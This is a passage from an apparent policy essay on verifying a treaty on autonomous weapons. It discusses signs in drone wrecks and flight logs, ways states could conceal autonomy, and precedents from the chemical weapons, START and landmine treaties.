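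The elements also leave out much of this subject because they cover only autonomous weapons. A decision-support system such as Lavender falls outside them, no matter how little the person approving its recommendations does.

### The same drone with a different setting

Before the adoption, the chair put on record that the group understood its description of an autonomous weapon to depend on what a system can do, not on what it was designed for. The description therefore covers a drone with an autonomous mode even if its owner promises never to use that mode.

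This definition closes an obvious loophole, but an inspector can't apply it by looking at the drone. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, points out that autonomy may be just one setting on a weapon otherwise flown by remote control. Building a simple autonomous weapon takes basic programming skills, not the special materials and rows of centrifuges that a secret nuclear programme needs, and hobbyists have built paintball turrets that aim and fire by themselves. To find out what a drone can do, inspectors would have to examine its software, but Turkey has put on record that the agreed text doesn't oblige states to share source code.

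The chair's reading makes a second distinction that an outside observer could not see. It treats a weapon that chooses among vehicles in a particular formation, already picked out by the people planning the attack, differently from one that searches for any vehicle of that class. Two identical missiles could hit two identical trucks, one in each way, and only the order given beforehand would show which was which.

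Gubrud and Altmann note that a ban on all armed vehicles without a crew would be easy to verify, because most of these vehicles have no room for a crew. Such a ban has no prospect of acceptance now that Russia and Ukraine have each fielded more than a million drones. In 2013, they also expected that powerful autonomous weapons would need large-scale testing that a state would struggle to hide. That may still hold for a swarm meant to attack warships, but a test of a small drone that recognises vehicles looks like any other flight.

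*Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer, 2021) argues for a legal duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. Such a duty regulates conduct, whereas older agreements such as the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited the number of tanks, guns and aircraft, which inspectors could count. A rule about conduct still applies when engineers invent a new kind of weapon, but it is harder to verify. A state can use the same drone lawfully in one attack and unlawfully in the next, so inspecting its arsenal reveals very little about compliance, and someone has to check the attacks themselves.

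### Signs that nobody was in control

Kallenborn proposes verifying human control during or after the fighting. Investigators would look for behaviour that a human operator could hardly produce, and examine drones that had crashed or been shot down. The table lists his main signs of a violation, with possible innocent explanations and ways a state could hide a violation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How a cheating state could avoid it |
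|---|---|---|
| The weapon reacts faster than a person could | A defence that the treaty allows to fire automatically | Program a random delay of a few seconds |
| Hundreds of drones attack at once | Routes programmed in advance | Attack in smaller groups |
| The wreck has no means of receiving commands | Somebody loaded a fixed target before launch | Fit a cheap receiver and ignore it |
| The flight log shows no human command | Jamming cut the link after the order | Encrypt the log or destroy it on impact |

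A state that adds a delay to hide its weapons' autonomy loses some of the speed that makes autonomy attractive, but it keeps the other benefits. Its drones still work when the enemy jams their radio links, and its army still needs fewer operators. Large swarms are harder to disguise, because drones on fixed routes don't adapt to what the enemy does. Kallenborn therefore treats a swarm's adaptation to events as more informative than its size.

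Examiners also need to know the local technology. Many drones in Ukraine have no radio link because their operators steer them all the way to the target through a fibre-optic cable. An examiner who found no aerial in the wreck and missed the cable connection would wrongly conclude that the drone was autonomous. Kallenborn regards the lack of a specialised AI chip as strong evidence that a drone could not operate autonomously. That is reasonable for drones that recognise people or vehicles by sight, but weapons that home in on radar signals have for decades chosen targets using simple rules that don't require such a chip.

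The side that was attacked will usually collect the wreckage, and it has a motive to accuse the attacker and time to alter the evidence. Inspectors would therefore want several wrecks from different places, or a sealed chain of custody from the crash site to the laboratory.

A drone's capability also doesn't prove how it was used. In March 2021, a United Nations report said that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers in Libya. A Turkish official denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2 this way but acknowledged that Turkish systems could have such a capability. Investigators could confirm that capability from a wreck, but to settle the dispute they would need a log of the particular flight or the operator's console.

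### An organisation that asks for the record

Signs like these are too weak to prove a violation, but they could give the treaty organisation that Gubrud and Altmann propose a reason to ask for the engagement record.

Suppose an army makes 1,000 drone attacks, of which 50 are illegally autonomous. Inspectors notice a suspicious sign in 30 of those 50 and in 38 of the 950 lawful attacks. More than half of the 68 suspicious attacks are lawful, so it would be wrong to punish anyone on that basis. But asking for 68 records instead of 1,000 is a modest demand, and an honest army could clear itself of the 38 false suspicions. The other 20 illegal attacks show no sign, so inspectors might catch them only by checking a random sample.

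Besides records, Gubrud and Altmann's plan would require states to declare the systems and programmes they were giving up, register every remotely operated weapon, and make violations a crime. Soldiers and citizens would have a duty to refuse to take part in violations and to report any they saw. This duty may worry a cheating government more than the technical measures, because a secret autonomous mode needs programmers, testers and crews who know about it. The duty would work only where people can report safely to someone outside the chain of command.

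A determined government could get round all this in several ways. It could keep a stock of unregistered drones, or supply them to an allied militia and deny responsibility. It could also claim that the enemy destroyed the console along with the file. In war that claim will often be true, so a treaty couldn't treat every missing file as proof of guilt. But if missing files had no consequences, a state with something to hide would do best to lose them. A fair rule would give little weight to a few losses spread across all attacks, but would require a state to explain why its army lost 2% of its files overall and 60% of those that inspectors asked for.

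The simplest way for a state to avoid inspection is to stay out of the treaty. Singapore warned the preparatory committee that a binding instrument would hardly be effective if the states most able to build and use these weapons didn't join. Strong inspection rules make those states more likely to stay out, but weakening the rules makes joining less valuable to everyone else.

### What older treaties offer

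The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, shows how inspectors can enter a secret site without learning all its secrets. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of another. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the organisation's executive council vote against it within 12 hours. Under "managed access", the inspected state may then remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also restrict sample analysis to testing for the presence of banned chemicals, and let inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random to inspect.

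Two of these methods would suit weapons records. Random selection would work as well for files as for buildings. A yes-or-no answer, like a check of a sealed code, would let the inspector confirm that a file is unaltered without seeing its contents. But if the computers were logged off, inspectors could not verify human control, because the evidence is on those computers.

In the convention's first 25 years, no state used its right to request a challenge inspection. Inspectors have had more success after attacks. In 2023, the organisation's investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the chlorine that killed 43 people in Douma in 2018. Syria, which was a member at the time, denied it. Laboratories can analyse the traces that chlorine leaves in a building, but a bomb crater looks the same whether or not a person chose the target.

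The START treaties on nuclear missiles offer a precedent for exchanging data. A missile on a test flight transmits telemetry, which is measurements of its performance. Under the first START treaty, signed in 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange recordings of this telemetry and, with some exceptions, not to encrypt it. New START, which was signed in 2010 and expired in February 2026, reduced the exchange to at most five launches a year for each side. Each side could detect the other's launches with its own satellites and radars, so it knew when a recording was due. Satellites can't detect every drone test, so states would not have the same check on each other's drone trials. They could still exchange data from a few trials to show how a weapon requests an order and what it does if none arrives, but a state could cheat by using different software in combat.

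The 1997 landmine ban relies more on outsiders. Members report on their own stockpiles, and a network of campaigners and researchers publishes an independent check, which Gubrud and Altmann call the treaty's de facto verification mechanism. This scrutiny can embarrass governments. Yemen admitted in 2013 that a violation had taken place two years earlier, after journalists and campaigners reported new mine victims near Sana'a. Mines are easier to monitor this way than autonomous weapons, because they stay in the ground and villagers find them, while a drone's autonomous setting is lost with the drone. Civil society could still collect wrecks, videos and witness accounts to help the organisation decide which records to request. But publicity doesn't stop a worried government from leaving a treaty. In 2025, five European countries that border Russia gave notice that they were leaving the landmine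 ban.

States regularly respect some weapons bans that have no compliance measures. Gubrud and Altmann mention the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets and blinding lasers, but armies gain little from either weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also lacks a verification system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining it. Autonomous weapons seem closer to biological weapons in this respect because they are militarily useful and easy to conceal, so a treaty without verification would probably restrain only the states that already meant to comply.

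### Verifying the order and verifying the judgement

Sealed records, wrecks and reaction times all help establish whether a person ordered an attack. A treaty could verify that reasonably well for registered weapons whose consoles survive. Assessing whether the person judged well would require evidence that states are much less willing to give foreigners.

A treaty that required only a record of a human order for each attack would be easy to satisfy. Suppose an army wants to make 1,000 autonomous attacks in a day. A clerk at a console who spent 20 seconds approving each target would finish in about five and a half hours. Every sealed record would then contain a real order that a person gave before the weapon fired. The army would have complied by adding one member of staff, and it would still attack the same targets.

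Inspectors could narrow this gap without reading any target files. States could declare their consoles, as they declare chemical plants, and the sealed records would show how many orders came from each. If 40 consoles issued 12,000 orders in a day, each issued one every 4.8 minutes on average, around the clock. Inspectors could then rule out a claim that someone at the console had spent 15 minutes on every target, although they couldn't tell whether any particular order was given carefully. The army might answer that other staff had studied the targets beforehand, but it would then have to show who they were and when they did it.

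The treaty could also let foreign observers watch seeded tests on invented targets. The Vienna Document, under which European states, the United States and Canada invite observers to large military exercises, is a precedent. Observers would see how many planted errors the analysts caught and whether a refusal stopped the attack, and the army would not have to reveal a real source or target. However, the army could send its best analysts to the test and use less skilled staff in real operations.
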